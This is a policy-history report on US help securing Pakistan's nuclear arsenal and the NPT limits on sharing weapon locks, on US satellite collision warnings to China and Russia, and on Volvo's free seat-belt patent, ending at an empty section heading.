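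The delay is good evidence that the White House thought the program required secrecy, but weaker evidence that it did. NBC reported the help on its evening news in February 2004, and two years later Steve Coll described it in the *New Yorker*, including the Kevlar blankets and fencing on offer. Neither report stopped the program. After the Times article, Pakistan complained of distortion but acknowledged the cooperation, and Grotto and Hammer found reports of continued training in 2009. Being able to play down the help may have mattered more to Pakistan than keeping it completely secret.

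The Columbia Journalism Review complained that secrecy had kept Times readers from a significant debate about policy and law. Secrecy also made it harder for independent experts to ask whether the money was doing any good.

### What Washington could see

American officials often could not tell what the help had accomplished. Pakistan was reluctant to show them how or where it used the equipment, because this would have revealed where its weapons were and how much bomb fuel it was making. It refused American experts direct access to the half-dozen or so bunkers that held the parts of about 50 weapons, according to a report carried by OODA Loop. "You are never sure what you really accomplished," a former official who had worked on the program told Sanger and Broad. The mock-up warhead store in Moscow had partly solved this problem in Russia.

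American officials nevertheless expressed confidence. Two intelligence assessments in November 2007 concluded that the arsenal was safe under the conditions at the time, and an official quoted in *Pakistan's Nuclear Security* was "very satisfied" with the progress after several years of American investment. But Admiral Michael Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told a Senate committee in May 2009 that "we're limited in what we actually know". The *New Yorker* later quoted a former intelligence official who said Pakistan had given the Americans "a virtual look" at its warheads and some of their locations. According to IDSA, an Indian research institute, Mullen said he was not aware of any such information.

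Pakistan's own efforts are easier to see. The Strategic Plans Division had 9,000 to 10,000 security personnel in 2007, and one of its officials later gave a figure of more than 25,000 in security and intelligence. The division also set up the screening system and a way of accounting for nuclear material that Feroz Khan thought might follow American laboratory procedures. American training probably shaped some of this, but the A. Q. Khan scandal had also convinced the Pakistanis that they needed better protection.

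Militants have not clearly tested the new defenses. They attacked the Kamra air base in August 2012, but Salik and Luongo's *Challenges for Pakistan's Nuclear Security* says that none of the military sites attacked up to then had held nuclear weapons or components.

In *Managing the Danger from Pakistan's Nuclear Stockpile*, Lewis (2010) gave American assistance some credit for an arsenal that was "largely safe and secure during peacetime". The Stimson Center, an American research organization, called the Bush administration's help only a first step and thought opportunities for theft were growing. In 2011 Gary Samore, the White House coordinator for arms control, said that Pakistan had good programs in place but that even the best might break down if tensions in Pakistani society got worse.

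In 2016, American officials still expressed confidence in Pakistan's nuclear security, except for its battlefield weapons. In early 2025, Kimball warned in *Pakistan and the Nuclear Danger in Asia* that an arms race among China, India and Pakistan was making nuclear escalation more likely. Better guards and staff checks do little to reduce that danger, even if they work as intended.

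## Whether the Nonproliferation Treaty forbids sharing weapon safety technology

The lawyers who advised against giving Pakistan permissive action links (PALs) relied partly on the Nonproliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. The treaty does not specifically mention locks, fences or safety devices. Whether it forbids sharing them depends on Article I and on whether the recipient exploded a nuclear device before 1967. American law on nuclear secrets is a separate and, for most recipients, bigger obstacle.

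### What Article I forbids

Article I begins by prohibiting the nuclear-weapon states that have joined the treaty from transferring nuclear weapons, other nuclear explosive devices, or control over either "to any recipient whatsoever". The ban includes transfers to allies and other nuclear powers, so the United States could not give even Britain a finished bomb.

The treaty's use of the word "control" arose from a dispute about NATO. According to NATO's *Negotiations of Articles I and II the NPT* (2018), a collection of documents from the time, American and Soviet negotiators worked closely on wording that would allow for the alliance's nuclear arrangements. The main worry was that allies might get to decide when to use American weapons based in Europe, so on a narrow interpretation, "control" means the ability to use the weapon.

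In the rest of Article I, nuclear-weapon states promise not "in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" any non-nuclear-weapon state, the treaty's term for a country outside their group, to manufacture nuclear weapons, obtain them by other means or gain control over them. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Threat Reduction Measures for India and Pakistan*, last updated in 2005, explains that the negotiators meant "manufacture" to cover the whole process of getting a weapon. They knew that even a hint about how to shape the nuclear core could be valuable to a beginner.

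Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that manufactured and exploded a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device before January 1, 1967. China qualifies because it tested in 1964, and Russia took over the Soviet Union's status, so the assistance ban does not cover American help to either of them. The ban does cover help to India, which first tested in 1974, and Pakistan, which first tested in 1998. India called its 1974 explosion peaceful, but this makes no difference because the definition includes explosive devices that are not weapons. The size of a country's arsenal doesn't matter either. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025*, estimate that Pakistan has about 170 warheads, but under Article I it is still a non-nuclear-weapon state, just like a country with none.

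Officials and journalists have sometimes overlooked this distinction. The Energy Department officials who cited the treaty against China's request for PALs in 1982 were probably wrong, since the assistance ban did not apply to China and PALs are locks rather than weapons. Sanger and Broad wrote that Washington devised negative guidance for France partly to get around the treaty. But the ban did not apply to France either, because it had tested a nuclear weapon in 1960, and the American officials who hesitated in the 1970s were worried about the Atomic Energy Act.

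India and Pakistan have never joined the treaty, so they are not bound by Article II, in which other countries promise not to seek or receive help in making nuclear weapons. Pakistan could therefore lawfully accept a lock for its weapons even if the treaty forbids the United States to provide one.

### Does a lock help anyone acquire a weapon?

On the strict reading, a donor who supplies a PAL assists or encourages the recipient's nuclear program, because the lock makes the recipient's weapons more usable. A strict reader can also cite the words "in any way" and the ban on helping a country acquire control over nuclear weapons, since a PAL's purpose is to control a weapon.

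On the permissive reading, the treaty allows sharing locks because a lock adds no weapon to the arsenal and limits who can use the existing ones. Pakistan's leaders already controlled their warheads, in the sense the negotiators cared about, before anyone offered them a lock. The Senate's 1968 hearings on the treaty also give this reading some support, since administration officials explained there that the treaty specified what countries could not do, rather than what they could.

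The permissive reading fits the text better on the question of usability. Article I forbids help with manufacturing or acquiring weapons, and deploying a weapon is neither. The United States wanted to keep India and Pakistan from deploying their weapons, but that was a US policy, which the strict reading in effect adds to the treaty.

The permissive reading is harder to apply to safety technology built into the warhead. Insensitive explosive and a core shaped to give no nuclear yield in an accident are parts of the bomb's design. If American experts helped Pakistan put them into its next warhead, they would be helping to manufacture it, even if they only wanted to prevent an accident. Sharing a lock may therefore be easier to justify under Article I than sharing some of the features that improve safety most.

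The spirit of the treaty supports arguments both for and against sharing. The preamble to the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN disarmament office (UNODA), calls for "every effort to avert the danger" of nuclear war, and a lock on a Pakistani warhead arguably serves that aim. But the next clause says that the spread of nuclear weapons makes such a war more likely, and a strict reader would argue that helping new nuclear powers encourages other countries to acquire the weapons.

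### From a fence to a lock inside the warhead

The Congressional Research Service's rule of thumb is that help becomes legally riskier the closer it comes to the weapons program. Food aid could in theory assist a bomb program by freeing money for other things, but governments allow it because the connection is so remote. Cash is riskier than goods because the recipient can spend it on anything.

A perimeter fence is easy to defend by this test because it has no effect on how a warhead works, even if it stands close to one. A strict reader could still object that the fence protects a weapons program and saves Pakistan money. American export rules were a more practical problem. Exporters needed a license even for ordinary goods if they knew the buyer would use them in nuclear work outside international inspection, so an American company might need one to send an ordinary shop camera to a Pakistani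 weapons laboratory. The Congressional Research Service thought India and Pakistan would probably find it cheaper and more acceptable to install commercial systems themselves.

A lecture on the two-man rule is even less likely to violate the treaty. The rule forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon, and even under a strict reading of the treaty, it is hard to see how teaching it would help a country build one. The lecturer would only have to leave out classified details of how American units apply the rule.

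The concept of a PAL has been public since the 1960s, so describing it to Pakistan reveals nothing new. But the Congressional Research Service pointed out that India and Pakistan had probably already exhausted the public sources. They would have had harder questions, such as whether a lock they had designed was in the right place in the firing circuit. A helpful answer would improve the design of a Pakistani warhead, which a strict reader of the treaty would call assistance. Negative guidance could therefore violate the treaty if given to Pakistan, though not if given to France.

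American officials can receive information about another country's arsenal without this problem, because listening does not assist that country. Musharraf told a journalist in 2009 that Pakistan had given State Department experts insight into how it commanded and guarded its arsenal, according to the Congressional Research Service.

A PAL built into a warhead is the hardest case. The permissive reading of the treaty allows a lock to be added to a finished warhead, because Pakistan has already manufactured the warhead. That reading is much weaker if Pakistan puts the same lock into new warheads, because the United States would then be supplying a component for a bomb under construction. Once Pakistan had the lock and knew how to copy it, the United States could do little to prevent its use in new warheads.

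### What the government's lawyers concluded

The main evidence that the law blocked PALs for Pakistan is Sanger and Broad's article (reprinted in the USAF Counterproliferation Center's *CPC Outreach Journal*, 2007). In debates in 1998 and 2001, atomic scientists favored sharing technology, while officials at the State Department and elsewhere ruled that the transfers would violate the treaty and American law. One legal analysis from 2001 found that aiding Pakistan's nuclear weapons program would be illegal even if the United States supplied only protective gear.

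The government then paid for fences and other protective gear anyway. Either somebody overruled the analysis or the lawyers found a way to treat the equipment as something other than aid to a weapons program. In 2005 the Congressional Research Service could find no public State Department opinion on what would violate Article I, so outsiders could not check the reasoning. The treaty provides for inspections of countries without nuclear weapons, but no procedure or international body exists to verify that nuclear-weapon states keep their promise not to help those countries get them.

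Congress seems to have taken a more permissive view. A 2002 law made it American policy to encourage India and Pakistan, and where appropriate work with them, to set up modern systems for protecting "nuclear devices" as well as nuclear material from theft, accidents and unauthorized use. Any help had to be consistent with the treaty, which implies that Congress believed some help with protecting weapons was lawful. But the provision did not mention PALs. In 2004 Senator Lugar, whose program had paid for similar work in Russia, said that helping Pakistan and India protect their arsenals would take "some diplomatic and administrative skill to stay within our NPT obligations".

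The lawyers objected that PAL technology was classified, and Agnew called their objection "nonsense". That objection concerned American secrecy rules rather than the treaty.

It is hard to tell how much the law mattered to the decision on Pakistan. Fear of revealing too much about American weapons had already counted against China's request, and officials who shared that fear might well have refused Pakistan even if the lawyers had approved. Citing a legal ban was also more polite than telling Pakistan it wasn't trusted.

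### The Atomic Energy Act

The Atomic Energy Act's limits on sharing Restricted Data apply to every foreign country, including nuclear-weapon states under the treaty. These limits hampered the talks with France. According to the Congressional Research Service, most information about nuclear weapons, including some about safety, security and firing mechanisms, is either Restricted Data or Formerly Restricted Data.

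The Act has exceptions, but Congress wrote them for military allies. The secretary of defense may share some Restricted Data for purposes such as joint defense planning or making an ally's missiles compatible with nuclear weapons. The president may also approve sharing information about the weapons themselves, but only if the recipient has made "substantial progress" in developing nuclear weapons and needs the information to improve its ability to design or build them. That last requirement is poorly suited to safety help, because a donor may want to prevent accidents without improving a rival's weapons.

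The test for equipment is nearly the reverse. The Act allows the transfer of non-nuclear weapon parts, which would seem to include a PAL, if they will not contribute significantly to the recipient's ability to design or build weapons. The recipient must again have made substantial progress toward nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service thought that neither India nor Pakistan met this condition as Congress intended it, because only Britain qualified when Congress wrote it in the 1950s. American officials tried to describe PALs to the British, who showed little interest.

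At least on paper, most programs, including the French talks and the 1994 agreement with Russia, shared only information that the Act did not restrict. According to Sanger and Broad, the United States and Russia also declassified some warhead information to speed up their specialists' discussions of safety and security. Declassification removes the legal problem but releases the information to everyone. A government can accept this for advice on dissolving explosive, but publishing the weak points of a lock would be reckless.

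### India as a test of the rules

India has the same treaty status as Pakistan, but there was less talk of an emergency there because worries about disloyal insiders centered on Pakistan and India kept its weapons program under strong civilian oversight. India is therefore a useful test of what the rules allow when there is less fear that terrorists will seize a bomb.

India took part in activities only indirectly related to its weapons. Its experts attended a Sandia course on protecting nuclear material in May 2002, and an American delegation went to India in 2003 to discuss reactor safety. These subjects raised fewer legal problems and were less embarrassing for India, which did not want to appear to need help. They were also useful for weapons security, since the methods for guarding plutonium at a civilian plant can also be used at a warhead store.

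Civilian nuclear trade was harder because a 1978 law barred major US nuclear exports to non-nuclear-weapon states unless they accepted international inspections of all their peaceful nuclear activities, which India did not. The law also cut off nuclear exports to any such state that tested a nuclear device after March 10, 1978, which covered India's 1998 tests but not its first. The president could waive the inspection requirement, but in 2005 the Congressional Research Service knew of no president who had done so.

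In 2006 Congress allowed the president to exempt India, and the two countries concluded a civilian nuclear agreement in 2008. India's status under the treaty did not change, and the United States was still obliged not to assist India's weapons program. The United States could change its own law for a country it wanted as a partner, but amending Article IX would have required the agreement of many other governments.

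### Whether help rewards proliferation

Even lawful help may encourage other countries to build nuclear weapons. After India and Pakistan held nuclear tests in 1998, Strobe Talbott, the US deputy secretary of state, wrote that accepting them as nuclear-weapon states would break faith with countries that had given up the option and might tempt others to "blast their way into the ranks of the nuclear-weapons states". In February 2005, the month North Korea declared that it had a nuclear weapon, a Chinese official said publicly that North Korea wanted to become the next India or Pakistan.

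The usual reply is that the weapons exist whether or not Washington recognizes them. John Wolf, the assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation, said in 2002 that the United States would not succeed in pressing India and Pakistan to disarm and should help them understand how to manage the dangers. Lewis thought the best arguments for sharing PALs were in articles by Dan Caldwell (1987) and Gregory Giles (1993). When those articles appeared, neither country had openly declared an arsenal. An American offer of PALs would have exposed what both governments preferred to keep vague, but this was no longer a reason to refuse after 1998.

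Talbott's argument is more convincing about recognition and trade than about locks. Pakistan lost almost all American aid in 1990 because of its bomb program, and no government would accept that loss to qualify for a coded switch and fencing. A government might accept it for prestige, or for a civilian nuclear agreement like India's. The argument also depends on what the recipient had promised. Agnew wanted to offer locks to any country with the bomb and named Iran as an example. Unlike India and Pakistan, Iran had promised under Article II never to build one, so help with an Iranian weapon would reward a broken promise.

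Secrecy reduces the reward, because a country gains no status from help that nobody knows about. The members of Congress who settled the final text of the 2002 law instead wrote a disclaimer saying that talks with India or Pakistan about securing their weapons would not amount to recognizing either as a nuclear-weapon state. The disclaimer may have addressed the legal concern, but a government deciding whether to build a bomb would probably care more about what India and Pakistan received.

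## American collision warnings to Chinese and Russian satellite operators

The United States warns China and Russia when one of their satellites, even a military one, may be about to collide with something. These conjunction warnings are free, and they face fewer legal obstacles than weapon locks because a 2009 law lets the U.S. military share such data with outsiders.

### Why one collision endangers everyone

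In January 2007 China destroyed one of its old weather satellites, Fengyun-1C, with a missile. The test left more than 3,000 fragments large enough to track, in orbits that many other satellites use. In February 2009 a working American communications satellite, Iridium 33, hit a dead Russian one, Cosmos 2251, and the collision added roughly 2,000 more. Fragments in these orbits can stay up for decades, and they move so fast that even a small one can wreck a satellite and create more fragments.

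In a June 2011 speech, State Department official Frank Rose said the United States had sent 677 warnings about the Chinese debris since May 2010, according to SpaceNews. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that he also said operators had moved satellites more than 100 times since the beginning of 2010 to avoid the debris.

Orbits have become much more crowded since then. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, the European Space Agency counts about 16,000 working satellites and 46,650 tracked objects. The agency estimates that more than 1.2 million pieces of debris are larger than a centimeter, so most dangerous debris is too small to warn anyone about. It thinks collisions could keep adding debris even if all launches stopped.

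A collision could also start a conflict, because a government might mistake the accident for an attack (United States Institute of Peace, 2023).

### From a radar track to a maneuver

Before the 2009 collision, the American military checked fewer than 200 of about 1,100 active satellites for possible collisions. By 2010 it had hired more analysts, bought more computing power and begun checking all active satellites, according to Bird's *Sharing Space Situational Awareness Data*. Bird was an Air Force major at Strategic Command, which ran the warnings at the time.

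Radars and telescopes measure where an object is. Software turns the measurements into an orbit and predicts the object's path, allowing for air resistance, the pull of the Sun and Moon and the pressure of sunlight. Computers then compare each active satellite's path with the paths of all other tracked objects.

In 2010 the U.S. military sent an emergency warning if it expected a satellite in low orbit to pass within one kilometer of another object, and within 200 meters in height, in the next 72 hours. Height had its own limit because objects whose orbits are far enough apart in height will miss each other even if one arrives earlier than predicted. For higher orbits the limit was five kilometers in any direction.

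The first warnings gave little more than the time of the encounter and the expected distance between the two objects. Operators complained that they couldn't tell whether the danger was serious or which way to move. They had to submit one maneuver plan after another and wait to hear whether each would work, much as the French did with their warhead designs. In May 2010 the Americans began to include the likely error in each direction, and within two weeks one operator reported that this had helped it avoid two unnecessary maneuvers. Since July 2010 fuller messages have given the position, speed and uncertainty of both objects.

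The operator decides whether to move its satellite. If it decides to, it can send the Americans its plan so they can check the new path for other collision risks.

### How likely is a collision?

A standard approximation gives the probability when the objects are small compared with the uncertainty about where they are:

P ≈ R²/(2σxσy) · exp[−½(x²/σx² + y²/σy²)]

P is the probability of a collision. R is the sum of the two objects' radii, so they touch if their centers come within R of each other. x and y are the predicted miss distances in two perpendicular directions, measured in the plane at right angles to the objects' relative motion at closest approach. σx and σy are the standard deviations of the errors in those predictions.

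Suppose that R is 10 meters, σx is 100 meters and σy is 200 meters, and that the objects are predicted to miss each other by 200 meters in the x direction and 0 meters in the y direction. The first part of the formula is 100/40,000, or 0.0025. The exponent is −2, and e⁻² is about 0.135. Multiplying the two gives a probability of about 0.00034, or about 3 in 10,000.

If better tracking halves both uncertainties and the predicted miss stays at 200 meters, the probability drops to about 3 in a million, and the operator can save its fuel. But very bad tracking also lowers the probability. With uncertainties ten times the original, the formula gives about 1 in 40,000, because the objects' possible positions are spread over a much larger region. An operator who sees a low probability therefore also needs to know how good the tracking was.

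Many operators start planning a maneuver at a collision probability of about 1 in 10,000, so only the first result would worry them. Operators of crewed stations and large constellations often act at lower probabilities. The Beijing Institute of Tracking and Telecommunications Technology, a Chinese military body, also uses 1 in 10,000, according to *Collision Risk Assessment for Spacecraft with CASS* (Ma and Huang, 2011). The institute also flags any pass closer than one kilometer in low orbit.

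Ma and Huang, who work at the institute, describe how it handled an American warning in July 2010 that Yaogan 7 would pass close to a discarded Russian rocket stage. Yaogan 7 is one of a series of Chinese observation satellites that Western analysts consider military. The institute obtained more precise tracking of the rocket stage, which put the collision risk at about 3 in a million, and China did not plan a maneuver. The institute later calculated that the orbits the United States publishes put the risk at 3.6 in 10,000.

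### Through embassies to Beijing and Moscow

On December 22, 2009, Strategic Command took over from the Air Force the job of sharing tracking data with foreign operators. Operators had to sign an agreement to get regular services, but the command could contact anyone in an emergency. In *The PLA’s New Base for Space Situational Awareness*, a paper from a US Air Force research institute, Burke (2023) writes that the first warnings to China came in 2009. The Chinese paper she cites describes the July 2010 warning but doesn't give a date for the first one.

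At first many warnings were slow to arrive because, Bird explains, a handful of governments had asked for messages to go through the State Department. The command sent the warning to the American embassy, which forwarded it to the host government, which had to find the right operator. This used up part of the 72 hours. Ma and Huang date the American message about Yaogan 7 to July 12, the day of the encounter, so China would have had very little time to move the satellite.

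In December 2014 General John Hyten, who led Air Force Space Command, said that warnings to China and Russia still went through the State Department and often through the two countries' foreign ministries. He said this sometimes took too long. China had recently asked for the warnings to go straight to its satellite operators, and Hyten promised to do that. SpaceNews quoted him as saying, "It's a big deal because they asked." He announced no similar change for Russia.

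The last official count that lists China and Russia separately is Rose's from 2011. In the previous 12 months, the United States had sent 147 warnings to China and 252 to Russia. Burke estimated in 2023 that China was probably getting at least a couple hundred a week. If she is right, China was receiving more warnings in a week than it had in the whole year Rose counted, although her figure may include several messages about the same encounter.

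### What a warning reveals

A collision warning is easy to give because it concerns a single event. It tells the recipient when and where a collision may happen, which is immediately useful, without explaining how to build a satellite or a radar. It loses most of its value after the encounter, whereas knowledge of how a lock works can stay useful for decades. The recipient doesn't have to install anything, so it need not fear a kill switch, and it can check the prediction with its own telescopes and radars, as China did in 2010.

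Reading the messages still takes some skill. In July 2010 Strategic Command held a workshop near Washington where specialists went through the new messages line by line, and it planned another in Germany for European and Asian operators. But an operator could learn to read the messages without revealing much about its satellites.

The United States limits access to the data behind the warnings. In 2010 it checked satellites against about 6,000 objects that it did not list publicly, some because they were secret and others because it did not yet have enough data to catalog them. It published only its less accurate orbits and gave the precise data only to the operators involved in a close approach. Precise orbits could show a rival how well American sensors work. UA.News' *US military granted SpaceX access to sensitive data*, which summarizes a Guardian report, gives the risk of revealing military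 capabilities as one reason for the limits on the most accurate catalog.

Even published orbits may help China's military. Burke describes a new Chinese base that tracks foreign objects in space and improves China's catalog partly by comparing what it detects with public catalogs. A better catalog would help China avoid collisions and, in a war, find American satellites. Individual collision warnings improve China's catalog much less than a complete list of orbits does.

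Bird thought the United States might suffer most from another collision because it depended heavily on satellites. "So I guess you could say that we're being selfish," he wrote. He also reported that officials had reviewed some old security rules and concluded that withholding the data was riskier than sharing it.

### Why the warnings often go unanswered

American officials have complained for years that they often get no reply. John Hill, a Pentagon official, told Congress that China and Russia often did not answer calls or emails, though the silence was "not 100 percent", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Lieutenant General DeAnna Burt, who had run the military's tracking organization, said in a May 2023 speech that warnings affecting the Chinese space station brought "no response, no thank you", according to SpaceNews. Her colleague John Shaw said that China had registered only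 "a couple" of email addresses for warnings, as Payload's *US Urges Open Comms With Beijing in Orbit* reports. General Stephen Whiting, the head of Space Command, told reporters in April 2024 that China still did not always reply, according to Defense One (2024).

One explanation is the number of messages. Burke thought China could not feasibly answer hundreds a week. She hoped the new base would give the Americans a clearer point of contact, and she suggested asking the base to confirm only the high-risk cases.

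The Beijing institute acted on an American warning in 2010, so China's silence doesn't prove that it ignores the warnings. Since January 2011, the institute has also used American orbit data in its routine checks of Chinese satellites. Burt said that if China warned her about a satellite, she would thank the Chinese but check the danger herself before moving it. There is less evidence about what Russia does with the warnings it receives. Rose said that a Russian delegation would visit the American warning center later in 2011, which suggests some interest.

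A reply to a warning matters most when both satellites can maneuver. If each operator moves its satellite without telling the other, both may move the same way and make a collision more likely. An operator warned about debris can avoid it without coordinating with anyone.

### The dispute over Starlink and China's space station

In December 2021 China complained to the United Nations that its space station had moved twice to avoid satellites from Starlink, the internet network owned by the American company SpaceX. The maneuvers took place on July 1 and October 21, according to the Newsweek report *China says U.S. ignored complaints after space station near misses in orbit*. Chinese astronauts were aboard both times.

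The United States replied in January 2022 that neither encounter had met its emergency criteria. It said it would have notified the designated Chinese contact directly if there had been a significant probability of a collision, according to the text in The Space Review. It also said it knew of no Chinese attempt to contact Space Command, SpaceX or any other American body before the complaint. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson answered that China had emailed the American side several times without a reply, according to Minter's *What If Satellites Collide Because No One Is Checking Email?* That February, Space Command told Breaking Defense it was still waiting for China to provide details.

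Neither government published the emails or tracking data that would settle who was right. Both could be telling the truth about the emails if China wrote to an unmonitored address. Both could also be right about the encounters. China had people aboard and may not have known what the Starlink satellites would do next, so it had reason to move at a lower risk of collision than the American criteria required. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) takes the episode as a sign that governments do not always agree on what is safe. A donor that warns only when its own threshold is met may therefore leave out cases that matter to the recipient.

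### China contacts NASA

On October 2, 2025, Alvin Drew, NASA's director for space sustainability, told a conference in Sydney that China's space agency had just contacted NASA about a possible collision between their satellites. The Chinese agency recommended that NASA not maneuver its satellite while China moved its own. Drew said NASA had sent China similar messages for years, but this was the first it had received from China. *China reached out to NASA to avoid a potential satellite collision* (Space.com) and *China and U.S. take initial steps toward space-traffic coordination* (Werner, 2025) both rely on Drew's account.

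China says it sent emails about close approaches in 2021, but Drew's "first" referred only to a Chinese offer to move out of the way of an American satellite. That offer is the best evidence so far that China has adopted the practice as well as received the warnings, though it is only one message. The Space Review reports that other people at the conference also saw more Chinese interest in coordination, but weren't sure whether China wanted to protect the orbits for everyone or simply had more of its own satellites to lose. China's motive matters less to the United States than whether China keeps sending such messages.

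They did not prevent a close pass two months later. In December 2025 Michael Nicolls, a SpaceX vice president, said that a satellite newly launched from China had come within about 200 meters of a Starlink satellite, and that as far as he knew nobody had coordinated the launch with SpaceX. CAS Space, the Chinese company that launched it, said that it checked its launches against known objects and that the encounter came almost two days after its rocket released the satellites. New satellites are hard for any warning service to cover. Bird noted that American analysts needed several days of observations to catalog the objects from a launch, so he wanted operators to share their plans in advance.

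### Who will send the warnings next

The United States plans to move the warning service from the military to the Office of Space Commerce, a civilian agency. The office's Traffic Coordination System for Space (TraCSS) began a trial on September 30, 2024, according to Cornelius and Collins. For now it runs alongside the military service, which will eventually stop sending routine warnings. Jewett (2026) reported in *TraCSS Traffic Coordination System Remains in Pilot Mode Due to Budget 'Uncertainty'* that in August 2026 TraCSS had more than 70 satellite owners and operators but was still in its pilot phase because of budget uncertainty. Britain and Australia were the only governments with accounts in June, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *"Pilot User" Map*.

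The White House asked for $11 million for the whole Office of Space Commerce in fiscal 2027, down from $52.5 million the year before. FedScoop's *Space commerce official says TraCSS work continues despite budget uncertainty* reports that the office's director told Congress he was considering fees. An executive order of December 2025 had already removed the government's commitment to provide basic warnings for free, according to SpaceNexus' *TraCSS User Fees*, although the office's *TraCSS Frequently Asked Questions* still says the aim is a free service. Charging would put American satellites at risk, because they too would have to dodge the debris if a foreign operator declined to pay and its satellite then hit something.

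SpaceX also offers free collision warnings through its Stargaze system, which it opened to outside operators on August 25, 2026, according to SatNews' *SpaceX Expands ‘Stargaze’ Free Space Safety Service for Commercial Satellite Operators* (2026). Stargaze relies on the cameras that Starlink satellites use to orient themselves by the stars, and SpaceX says it can check for collisions within minutes rather than hours. Operators who want the warnings have to share their planned trajectories. SpaceX has more to gain than anyone from knowing its competitors' trajectories because it has about 11,000 satellites in orbit.

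To use SpaceX's free Stargaze service, a Chinese operator would have to send the company its plans. It might hesitate to do so because, UA.News reports, SpaceX gives the US government access to Stargaze's sensors and receives some of the military's most accurate tracking data in return.

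## Volvo's seat belt patent and the slow spread of a free design

In 1959 the Swedish carmaker Volvo began selling cars with a three-point seat belt designed by its engineer Nils Bohlin, and it let competitors use his patent for free. None of the obstacles that kept nuclear weapon locks from China and Pakistan applied to the belt. No secrecy law covered it, and rivals who copied it had no reason to fear a kill switch. Even so, in 1978 fewer than one in five American motorists whose cars had belts wore them.

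### How the belt holds a person in place

In a crash, the car stops and the people in it keep moving. To stop a 75-kilogram person moving at 50 kilometers an hour within half a meter, a belt has to pull with a force of about 1.5 tonnes. The belt's design determines which parts of the body take that force.

A lap belt holds only the hips, so the chest and head swing forward into the steering wheel or dashboard. If the strap rides up over the hip bones, it presses into the abdomen. The diagonal belt, popular in Sweden in the late 1950s, holds the chest, but the wearer can slide out underneath it or fly out of the car if a door opens. Bohlin (1981), in *Refinements of Restraint System Design*, recalls that Volvo's accident investigators saw these faults in real crashes and that the company found them unacceptable.

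*Safety belt*, the American version of Bohlin's patent, describes three mountings on the car body, one behind the shoulder and one on the floor at each side of the seat. A continuous strap runs from the shoulder mounting down across the chest to the floor on the other side, then back across the hips. Some earlier harnesses put much of the load from the chest strap on the backrest, which could bend forward or break loose in a crash. These harnesses also pressed down on the wearer's spine.

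The most important feature of Bohlin's belt is the low point where the chest and lap straps meet. In a crash, the chest strap pulls upward on whatever holds its lower end. In Bohlin's belt the car floor holds it, so the lap strap stays on the pelvis. Many competing three-point belts joined the straps at a buckle on a short extra strap, higher up against the body, so the chest strap could drag the lap strap up into the abdomen. Volvo called its own layout a V and the competing one a Y.

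In 1976 the Dutch road safety institute SWOV compared lap belts with three-point belts and found the difference too small to justify preferring either. Bohlin (1977), in *Fifteen Years with the Three-Point Safety Belt*, replied that the comparison included very few serious injuries and grouped good three-point belts with bad ones. He was defending his own invention, but his second objection is fair, because Y belts, one of the bad designs, were common in Europe when SWOV collected its data.

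### An earlier three-point patent

The three-point belt predates Bohlin. Two Americans, Roger Griswold and Hugh DeHaven, had already patented a combined shoulder and lap belt. The references on Bohlin's patent date their patent to February 1951 and its publication to June 14, 1955. (The History Channel's *Who Invented Seat Belts* says they applied in 1955, but that was the year of the grant.) The patent's text, quoted in Suiter Swantz IP's *Patent of the Day*, extends the idea to dentists' chairs and operating tables.

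Others in Sweden were also working on seat belts. Two engineers at Vattenfall, the state power company, had developed the diagonal belt after road accidents among its staff increased. Andréasson and Bäckström (2000), in *The seat belt*, a history that Vattenfall published, describe the three-point belt as an outgrowth of that work. The company that became the belt maker Klippan applied for a patent on its own three-point belt in 1957. According to the Swedish Intellectual Property Office's *Life-saving invention*, the office was unsure whether Bohlin's belt was new enough to patent because another three-point belt existed.

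Bohlin filed for a patent in Sweden on August 29, 1958, and in the United States on August 17, 1959. US patent 3,043,625 was issued on July 10, 1962. Its main claim covers a chest strap and hip strap that form one continuous sling, with a junction that the wearer can attach to and release from the floor. A competitor therefore needed Volvo's permission to make this design, but could make some other kind of three-point belt without it.

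### What "opening" the patent meant

Volvo's successors agree that the design was free but are vague about how it was released. Volvo Cars' *3-point safety belt from Volvo* says the company "immediately" made the patent available to all carmakers. An anniversary release from Volvo calls it an "open patent", free for anyone to use, and Volvo Group's *The three points that saved one million lives* describes a gift to the industry "without payment or claims". Accounts of the timing differ. *Nils Bohlin*, a biography from Lemelson-MIT, an American program that honors inventors, dates the decision to about 1963, when every new Volvo had front belts. Berg (2022), in *Sixty years of Volvo's seatbelt patent*, ties the release to the grant of the American patent in 1962.

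"Open patent" has no fixed legal meaning. An owner can sign a free license with each user, promise publicly not to sue anyone, or never charge for the patent's use. A written license protects the user best, since an owner who has promised nothing may change its mind. None of these accounts reproduces a license, a waiver or a board decision, and the American patent contains no dedication to the public. Bohlin's two long histories of the belt, from 1977 and 1981, don't mention the release, although he lists Volvo's other contributions in detail and with evident pride.

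No document shows when the patent became free or on what terms. The story may still be true. Volvo may have thought the matter too routine to record, and there is no sign that it ever charged or sued a competitor.

Whether Volvo released the patent in 1959 or 1963 makes little difference for American carmakers. The American patent was not granted until July 1962, so with the later release they would have owed at most about a year of royalties. American patents then lasted 17 years from the grant, so this one would have expired in July 1979 even if Volvo had never released it.

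### What Volvo gained

Gunnar Engellau, who ran Volvo from 1956, had both personal and commercial reasons to care about seat belts. Volvo Cars reports that a relative of his had died in a road accident partly because of the shortcomings of a two-point belt. Volvo Cars (2009) writes that he saw the advantage of giving the company a distinct profile, and that safety was the obvious choice. A free patent suited that image, and Volvo still draws on it. Since 2019, Volvo Cars has also publicly shared its safety research, which is based on crashes involving more than 50,000 cars.

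Volvo also gained a head start on regulation. Sweden's belt rules of July 1966 in practice banned the Y belt, and Bohlin described them as largely an adoption of Volvo's thinking from 1959. Some competitors had to change their belts, but Volvo did not. The government would have found it harder to write Volvo's design into its rules if every other carmaker had then owed Volvo money. Removing that obstacle may have been the most useful effect of the free patent, though no official is on record as saying so.

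How much Volvo gave up is unclear. For several years most competitors did not want the design even for free, which is hard to reconcile with Calloway's claim in *Volvo Patented the Three-Point Seat Belt in 1959* that the patent was close to the most valuable thing a carmaker could hold.

### The study of 28,000 crashes

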